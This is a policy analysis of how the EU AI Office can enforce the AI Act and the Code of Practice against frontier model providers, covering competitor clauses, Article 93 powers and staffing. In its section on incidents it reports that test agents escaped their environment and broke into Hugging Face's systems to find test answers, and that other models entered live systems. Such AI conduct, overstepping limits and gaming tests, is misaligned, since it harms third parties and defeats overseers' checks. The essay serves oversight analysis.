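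But Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The hypothetical provider from earlier had an unrestricted model with a remaining risk of 0.2% a year, twice its limit of 0.1%. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards and a risk of 0.5%. The provider can now argue that criminals will choose the competitor's model, so releasing its own adds almost nothing to the total danger. If that is right, the provider could meet OpenAI's conditions for lowering requirements.

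Under the Code, the provider must still decide whether the risk from its own model is acceptable. It may lower its estimate if criminals use other models instead, but it needs evidence that the figure has fallen to 0.1% or less. A comparison with a worse model is not such evidence, and some criminals might use both models. The Code does permit comparison with a safe reference model, but a poorly protected competitor's model would not qualify.

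OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each must remain stricter than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that has hardly any. The AI Office seems to see this danger, since its July 2026 discussion with signatories left room for such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

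A company would be in conflict with the Code if it used a competitor clause in its voluntary policy to proceed with a model whose risk it had not found acceptable. The clause itself is not a breach, because a company can relax its own promises and still keep the commitments it made by signing the Code. OpenAI did not invoke its clause in the September posts about Astra, where it claimed to have strengthened its safeguards. It began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, so the clause may change.

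Farrell reports that about a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a similarly capable model with far fewer restrictions. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, even though Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for Anthropic to continue.

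### Separate documents for legal obligations

Both companies keep a document for legal obligations separate from their general policy. OpenAI published its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 for the Code and California's law on frontier AI. Its sections on accepting and reducing risk prohibit deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, and they make no exception for what competitors do.

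On competition, OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is stricter than its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) presents them the other way around, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the two documents conflict over a release, OpenAI has to follow the Frontier Governance Framework to keep its commitments under the Code.

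The legal document also covers fewer models than the Code. OpenAI applies its process to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use without that limit. A model that could help OpenAI's staff, or a thief, build a weapon would therefore fall under the Measure before release, but perhaps not under the published process.

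Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, uses almost the same words as Critical, so Astra should meet both. Because the Code requires a tier that the company's models have not yet reached, OpenAI then needed a fourth, which the AI Office's fuller version of the framework may already include.

Anthropic announced its legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes it as the company's framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The framework has tiers for cyber offence, the risk that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but Anthropic did not refer to those tiers when it explained the restriction. A competitor exception in this framework would conflict with Measure 4.2, just as one in OpenAI's document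 would.

Both legal documents reflect more than EU law. Both companies illustrate systemic risk with the same figures, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. These figures are not in the Act and appear to follow California's law. The companies' own policies also shaped the documents. When Anthropic signed the Code, it wrote that the Frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Some of the influence has therefore run from company practice to the Code.

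### Did the EU rule cause these decisions?

Providers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic decided against general sales of its most capable model, Mythos, and OpenAI abandoned a planned launch. A legal commentary on Mondaq presents the Mythos restriction as an example of compliance in practice, because Anthropic has signed the Code, whose examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and widening it in stages.

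But a company can act as a rule requires for other reasons. Anthropic restricted Mythos almost four months before the Commission could fine anyone. It denied that its own policy had required the decision and said it wanted to put cyber defence first. OpenAI announced its decisions on GPT-6 Astra after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun, but it justified the release under its own framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to avoid a scandal but also to keep releasing products.

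The Code may have influenced the developers even though they did not mention it. A company has little reason to tell customers that a regulator might object to its product. The reasoning that the Code requires goes into Frameworks and Model Reports, which the public mostly does not see. The Code may also have affected how staff test models and record decisions long before anyone considered a particular release.

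On the public evidence, the companies seem to have made these decisions for their own reasons. This is clearest for Mythos, because Anthropic said the most about what did and did not lead to its decision. It is less clear for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI has published so little about how it reached its decision. The restraint is still real, but a company that decides this way can also decide to release its next model.

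The companies' internal records would be the best evidence of whether the Code influenced a decision to withhold a model. It probably did if a company recorded a dated acceptance determination that the systemic risk was not acceptable and withheld the model as a result, but probably did not if staff completed the EU paperwork after executives had already decided. The AI Office can ask for such records even when the public cannot see them.

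All three decisions applied worldwide, so they cannot show whether European rules made a difference. If a company released a model in the United States but withheld it in the EU, and gave systemic risk as the reason, that would be much better evidence. A consistent difference between signatories and companies such as Meta that have not signed would also be much better evidence, but there are too few cases to compare yet.

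Public cases are also a biased sample, because a company can earn credit for withholding a model but has good reason not to publicize that it released one after inconclusive tests. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety, but their fears are not evidence that executives have done so.

The most informative case would be one where the Code prohibits a release that a company's own policy allows. Suppose a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a signatory has a similar model whose risk it cannot show to be acceptable. The signatory's voluntary policy might then allow a release, but Measure 4.2 would not. If the signatory kept its model off the EU market because of the Measure, while losing customers to the competitor, the Code would have changed the signatory's behavior.

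## What can the AI Office order, and in what sequence?

The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, test its model, and ask the provider to add safeguards or take the model off the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. These powers come from Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the Act, which the Omnibus did not change. The Office can often skip a step, but the Commission cannot request new safeguards against a systemic risk until an evaluation of the model has given it serious grounds for concern.

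This condition shifts the burden of proof. A signatory of the Code must be able to show that the risk is acceptable before it releases a model, but after release the Commission must show why the provider should change the model. Doubt therefore counts against the provider before release and in its favour afterwards.

### Alerts and requests for information

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it is not obliged to act on an alert and does not need one to start. A company that builds products on a model can also complain about the provider, and a well-supported complaint can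 give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq.

Requests for information are the easiest power to use. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting a breach. It could therefore ask for a company's record of its acceptance determination, including any earlier rounds in which the model failed. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

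Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". A model provider must answer even a simple request, because Article 91 provides that it "shall supply the information requested". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. The rule is different when the Office investigates AI systems, where a simple request carries no duty to reply.

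### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, but must consult the AI Board first. It can do this only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Panel.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Office should get access to a model only as a last resort. The Act partly supports this for compliance checks, but it sets no such condition when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, so in that case the Office can go straight to testing.

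The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers began. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. It can ask for access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) and for access to the source code, the weights (the model's parameters) and the servers that host the model. It can also ask for any access that the provider's own employees have.

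The Commission may require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe objected that logs are part of the security that Article 55 demands. The Commission kept the rule, with good reason, since a provider that could read the test questions could prepare its model for them.

The Commission can choose its experts through an open call or from a standing list, but appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly is probably quickest. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointment because the Panel also raises alerts, so an expert who helped to raise an alert could then test whether it was justified. Under the final rules, the provider can submit reasoned concerns about an expert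 but cannot veto the appointment.

### The gaps in Article 93

Article 93 contains the power to have a model changed or removed. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request providers, "where necessary and appropriate", to do any of the following:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
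- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It omits Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to request better tests from a provider that tested its model badly.

*Recital 164*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports a wider reading of point (a). Under the recital, compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, and Article 55 is not excluded. The lawyers' note on Mondaq also treats corrective measures as a general next step after information requests and evaluations, without distinguishing between articles. But a recital cannot add an article to the list in point (a). The narrow reading also gives point (b) a purpose.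 Its condition would achieve little if the Commission could demand the same safeguards under point (a) as compliance with Article 55.

The narrow reading seems better, but under it point (a) gives the Commission no power to request that a provider repair an inadequate assessment. This is awkward because inadequate assessment is the Commission's easiest case against a doubtful Model Report, since it can often prove this from documents without showing that the model is dangerous. The Commission can still fine the provider for that breach of Article 55.

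Under point (b), the Commission needs a "concern" that is serious, supported by evidence and raised by an Article 92 evaluation. It does not need proof that harm will occur. On a literal reading, an admission by the provider, a serious incident or a finding by outside researchers is not enough, although any of them could be a reason to start an evaluation. Recital 164 is looser here too, since it refers only to "identified systemic risks".

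The earlier example of a hypothetical provider illustrates the shift in the burden of proof. The provider released a model only to vetted users. Without other safeguards, that version had a 0.3% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose the Office's evaluators find that the safeguards stop between 60% and 75% of cases. The remaining risk is then between 0.075% (0.3% × 0.25) and 0.12% (0.3% × 0.40), so it could be above or below the provider's limit of 0.1%.

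If the provider had got this result before release, it could not have shown that the risk was below its limit, and Measure 4.2 would have barred the release. After release, the Commission has the same figures but needs a serious and substantiated concern. It could argue that a fair chance of exceeding the limit is serious enough when the harm would be catastrophic. The provider could reply that the evidence is just as consistent with an acceptable risk. Article 93 does not settle which of them is right.

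Point (c) sets no condition of its own. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw its model without an evaluation, but requires one before the Commission can ask for a better filter. The legislators can hardly have intended the harsher measure to be easier to obtain. The note on Mondaq treats restricting a model's availability as the last step in an escalation, for "serious cases". That reading is sensible, but the word "serious" does not appear in point (c), and Article 93 does not set an order of steps.

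The main limits on ordering withdrawal are probably the words "necessary and appropriate" and the general principle in EU law that a measure must go no further than its aim requires. If better safeguards would be enough, withdrawal is not necessary. The Commission will usually have to test the model to know that they would not be enough, so in practice it may need an evaluation before using point (c). It could do without one if the evidence was already plain, for example if the provider's own tests showed that every safeguard failed.

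The Commission might also use the word "restrict" to avoid the condition in point (b). It could ask the provider to limit the model to vetted users until the filters improve, which comes close to requesting mitigation without an evaluation. The provider could fairly argue that this defeats the condition the legislators wrote.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures rather than "order" them. A request still has much of the force of an order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. Recital 164 also calls the obligations "enforceable" through such requests. But nothing in Article 93 lets the Commission switch off a model whose provider refuses and accepts the fine.

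### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, demands access to a model or requests a measure, but it never has to. In July 2026 a Commission official said that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so these talks will probably be common.

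During talks about a measure, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to mitigate that risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The provider avoids a finding against it, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to prove that they were necessary.

Article 93(3) does not repeat the condition in point (b), so the Commission can apparently accept commitments before any evaluation. In the example with safeguards that stop between 60% and 75% of cases, the provider might agree to improve them to at least 80%. The Commission could then make that improvement binding, even though it might not have been able to request it. But the Commission cannot start this process alone, because only the provider can offer commitments.

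The Commission can reopen closed proceedings to fine a provider if the provider breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. It is less clear that the Commission can fine the provider for breaking the commitment itself. Article 101 allows fines for failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a commitment that the provider offered is not obviously a requested measure. The Commission would be safer fining the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55.

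### Hearings and fines

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

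Fines have a longer procedure. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

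The Commission can use its other powers, including requesting a withdrawal, without first opening fine proceedings. If it has opened proceedings and wants to impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed, and a few named outside advisers can normally see the full file.

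These rules protect the provider from a hurried decision, but the Commission has no deadline for completing an evaluation or a fine case. It can impose a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct was continuing, within five years of its end. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or model access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time when the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

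A model provider that refuses to comply probably does not face periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of refusal. Article 101 provides only for fines. The limitation rules also mention periodic penalty payments, but an implementing regulation is a weak basis for adding another kind of penalty.

### Urgent cases

The implementing regulation gives the Commission one much faster power. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before opening fine proceedings, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. It does not need an evaluation to do this, but it must find on first examination that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

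This power appears to fix two of the weaknesses in Article 93, because it lets the Commission issue an order and do so before testing the model. CCIA Europe argued that the power goes beyond the Act, which gives such powers only over AI systems, but the Commission kept it in the final text.

The objection is serious. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise rules on how it carries out evaluations and fine proceedings, and an implementing regulation can't create powers that the law it implements doesn't grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to seek a restriction without an evaluation, so the regulation only adds an urgent procedure. But Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, whereas the regulation lets it order one, which weakens that reply.

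CCIA Europe also complained that the draft did not give providers a right to be heard. Article 94 should give them one, though in urgent cases the hearing can follow the order. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission could get around this by sending a request under Article 93 along with the order, since refusing that request is clearly a listed ground.

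### Can the Commission act before release?

The Commission has no general power to inspect new models before they reach the market. It can probably investigate a model that a provider is preparing to sell in the EU, but it cannot delay the launch just because the investigation is unfinished. Stan's (2026) report in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release is therefore at best half right.

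The argument that the AI Office has no power over a model before it is placed on the market rests on the Act's scope, which excludes models still in research and development. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes Recital 97, under which the obligations apply once such a model is placed on the market.

The Commission has a good case for requesting information about a notified model before its release, because the duties to notify the Commission and to assess risks from development already apply by then, and it must be able to check compliance with them. Its case for testing the model before release is weaker but still reasonable. Article 92 does not expressly require the model to be on the market, and investigating a systemic risk would often be more useful before launch.

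Even then, the company does not have to wait for the result before launching the model. To stop the launch, the Commission would need an interim order based on an apparent infringement, such as a failure to notify or a plainly inadequate assessment of development risks. If a company does not intend to offer the model in the EU, the Commission can rely only on the disputed argument that the Act covers internal use.

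This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026, the Commission had met with Anthropic several times without getting access to the model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). An EU spokesperson promised that after August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed, model access". That would be straightforward if an EU partner already had the model, but the Act does not clearly entitle the Commission to access if nobody in the EU has it.

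### A second route through the provider's own products

The Omnibus also gave the Office powers over AI systems. Under the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or by a company in the same group. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, such as safety components in critical infrastructure and certain systems for courts and the police.

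These powers are stronger than those over models in several ways:

- The Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
- It can order a company to correct a breach, and can have the system withdrawn or recalled.
- It can fine a company for breaking a commitment that it has made binding.
- It can impose daily penalties on a company that resists an investigation or ignores an order.

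On the most natural reading of an unclear sentence, the daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion has an average daily turnover of about €55 million, so it could be charged up to €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach 3% of yearly turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05). Because the total grows each day, a daily penalty gives a company that has already refused a reason to comply, which a single fine does not.

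The second route may also be faster. The Office can order changes without first conducting a model evaluation, and the Act's usual procedure for AI systems that present a risk gives companies at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system once an authority has found a breach. But the Omnibus requires the Office to send preliminary findings before it adopts a formal non-compliance decision. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the Office cannot use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. A company could argue that this rules out the quick procedure.

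The greater limitation is that the company must have broken a rule about AI systems, but Article 55 is a rule about models. A chatbot that helps someone make a weapon does not necessarily breach any rule for systems, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Harmful manipulation is better covered, because Article 5 already bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques to cause significant harm. Removing ChatGPT would also leave OpenAI's models available to other companies, whose own products would stay on sale.

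The second route could still help the Office investigate the model. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include enforcing Article 55. If an inspection of a chatbot uncovered internal doubts about the underlying model, the Office could apparently use them in a case about that model. But it would need a genuine reason to investigate the chatbot, and much of the best evidence would be on premises outside the EU, which its inspectors have no power to enter.

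On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation for cases about AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft covers access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods, and that the Commission planned to adopt it in the last quarter of 2026. Six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft, but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The draft does not add an urgent procedure or make the Office's existing measures quicker.

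### From a doubtful Model Report to a withdrawal request

Suppose the provider puts its restricted model on the EU market on 1 March 2027 and delivers the full Model Report on 22 March, after the permitted delay. In the report, the provider claims that its safeguards stop 80% of cases. The sample outputs suggest that the testers mostly imitated casual users, but people who pass the vetting are likely to be more skilled. The provider's argument for safety is therefore weak, but the Office has no proof that the model is dangerous.

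A realistic schedule might look like this. The durations are estimates for a cooperative provider and an Office that gives the case priority.

| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The Office examines the full Model Report | 4 weeks | 19 April |
| Structured dialogue about the tests | 3 weeks | 10 May |
| Request for information, reply and analysis | 5 weeks | 14 June |
| Consultation of the AI Board, choice of experts, access to the model | 3 weeks | 5 July |
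| Evaluation and written results | 6 weeks | 16 August |
| Talks about commitments and hearing of the provider | 3 weeks | 6 September |

Two of these figures have some basis in the rules. The six weeks for the evaluation include the Code's 20 business days plus time for writing. The last step has to include the 10 working days for a hearing.

The evaluators, who imitate skilled attackers, find that the safeguards stop between 45% and 55% of cases. The remaining risk is therefore between 0.135% and 0.165% a year, all of it above the provider's own limit of 0.1%. This range supports a serious and substantiated concern much better than one that includes the limit would. The provider offers a new filter as a commitment, but the evaluators bypass it within days. The Commission can now explain why mitigation alone would not be enough, and it requests withdrawal on 6 September, when the model has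 been on the market for 27 weeks.

The Office could send the withdrawal request eight weeks earlier, on 12 July, if it skipped the first dialogue and the request for information and evaluated the model for systemic risk at once. But it would be more likely to test the wrong thing, because it would know less about how the provider had reached its conclusion. The case could easily take several months longer if the provider asked for extensions, disputed the terms of access or objected to the experts.

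If the provider refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission has to resort to a fine. It might give the provider three weeks to comply, until 27 September, and then need three months to prepare its preliminary findings. The provider would have at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission would then need perhaps two months to reach a decision. It would therefore impose the fine in late March 2028, more than a year after the launch. Without an interim order, the model could remain on sale throughout. The provider might by then have replaced it with a newer one. The Commission could still fine the provider for the old model, but it would need a new evaluation to have the new one changed.

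## Can the AI Office tell when a provider's judgement is wrong?

The AI Office can probably tell when a provider has argued badly for a model's safety, because gaps in the argument are visible in the documents. But it would often struggle to show that a well-argued judgement is wrong. If a model is more dangerous than its provider's tests suggest, the documents may look the same as those for a safe model, so the Office needs its own test results. In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Office sent questions to companies and received answers. There is no public sign that it has used those powers to test a model, or that it has found that a provider misjudged a risk.

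### What the Office hears from providers

Most of what the Office knows about a model comes from the company that developed it. From a good Model Report, a specialist can judge whether the sample outputs show that the company tested the model rigorously, and whether the safety margin fits the weaknesses the company admits. But the Office can't learn from the report what tests the company never ran would have shown.

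Providers must also report serious incidents. These reports are valuable because they describe model behaviour that nobody had planned for, but they cover only the incidents a provider has noticed.

Events in the summer of 2026 exposed this weakness. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems, because a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet.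 Anthropic seems to have discovered these breaches only because the OpenAI incident prompted it to check.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to reporters in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. But she said that the Commission did not have complete information, that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In October she had also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

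The Office has some sources that do not depend on a provider being candid. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler. A whistleblower could tell it about a test that a company ran and left out of its report. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to describe their worries to a journalist, Mills. However, most of the two companies' employees work in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation probably offer little protection. The Office has not published how many useful tips it has received.

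### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which rules out the date of 29 August given in some other accounts.

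The Commission sent questions about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. Virkkunen gave these figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* and confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Euractiv had earlier reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone, so the totals are uncertain. But Arab 48's figure of more than 30 companies asked about safety is almost certainly too high. The Commission did not write to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

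The requests were binding, despite the word "simple" in their title. Euractiv reported that a company that did not reply would risk a fine only after a second request. The Commission may plan to proceed this way, but the Act does not require a second request before a fine. Every company replied, so nobody has tested this.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and the buildings and computers that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
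- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). These questions all concern a company's safeguards and procedures. The answers should show the Office whether a company has a serious process, but they will not show whether its conclusion about a particular model is right.

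DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that when Virkkunen spoke in Lisbon, eleven weeks after the requests went out, the Office had all the replies and was still analysing them. The hypothetical schedule in the previous section allowed five weeks for the request, reply and analysis in a single urgent case. The Office was dealing with many companies at once, but the difference still suggests that five weeks is optimistic.

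### What the Commission asked about the incidents

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the Office also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. By early December, neither the companies nor the Commission had made the answers public.

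Press reports had announced an investigation of the incidents three weeks earlier. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the existing requests with the two cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the Office had sent those requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen later gave a more precise account, describing the August request as a general one to the leading companies and the November questions as the first specifically about the incidents. The incidents may well have shaped the August questions on containment, but the August request was not an investigation of a particular attack.

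The companies could object that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Office will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

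The comparison explains why the Commission cares about the incidents, but it is a weak legal argument, because the Act applies to models that companies place on the market and does not mention escapes. The Commission has a stronger legal basis for most of what it asked, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU and must assess the risks that arise from developing them. If the same staff and similar test environments produced those models, a breakout is evidence of how well the company assesses those risks. A company could more easily resist questions about a model it never intends to sell.

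### Staff and expertise

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. In 2025 the chairs of the Code had urged the Commission to expand the safety unit to 100 people. The Office may have hired more people since, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 40 can test a model themselves and how many draft decisions or manage contracts.

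If the 40 divided their time equally among the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, each company would get about four people to cover weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. Each company's most capable models normally need an updated Model Report at least every six months, so the Office could expect at least 20 long technical reports a year, besides incident reports and new releases. The 40 could read everything and examine one or two models closely, but they probably could not check every provider's main claims by experiment.

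The Office can draw on others' expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, whose experience includes frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

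The Panel adds a great deal of knowledge, but its members have other jobs. Most work in universities and serve in a personal capacity for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. They first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Euronews reported that in October they warned of inadequate safety practices at leading laboratories and of incidents that may go unreported.

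The Panel depends on the Office for confidential evidence. A third of its members (20 if all 60 seats are filled) can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the Office may refuse, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. A formal alert needs a simple majority and must describe a concrete risk, which experts may find hard to do if they have not seen the company's tests.

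### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has more technical capacity than the AI Office but less legal power. It cannot demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers, which often let it test models before release. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it had advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. The AI Office recruits on the Commission's fixed pay scales, which makes it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids to provide the AI Office with technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million over three years. At its 2025 budget, the Institute would spend more than twenty times that in the same period.

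The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers tests of more than 30 advanced models and says the Institute found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A regulator needs this kind of finding to check a provider's claim, because it shows both that the safeguards improved and that they could still fail.

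Voluntary cooperation gives the Institute earlier access than the Act clearly guarantees to the Commission. But a developer can stop cooperating, and the Institute cannot issue orders based on its findings. The AI Office could use British results to decide where to look, although the Commission would still need an evaluation under Article 92 before it could request new safeguards.

### Outside evaluators

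Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The requirement to use outside experts comes from Appendix 3.5 of the Code, so it applies only to signatories, and it has two exceptions. Virkkunen was not quite right to tell the reporters in Lisbon that the Act requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models.

The Code lets a signatory go without independent external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe or safer than an accepted one. The second is when the signatory has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. In that second case, the signatory must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

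The second exception is reasonable in principle, because few people know enough about a subject such as engineered viruses and also know how to test an AI model and protect the results. Without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release indefinitely. But the company can influence whether it finds anyone. Good evaluators may turn down an offer that gives them too little time or access, or strictly limits what they can publish. The company also judges who is qualified. It could therefore release the model with no independent evidence and a slightly wider safety margin, whose size it chooses itself.

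The AI Office has started to define what counts as a proper outside evaluation. It has published the European Commission's report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the August requests came with guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. The more specific this guidance is, the harder it will be for a company to claim that no suitable evaluator was available.

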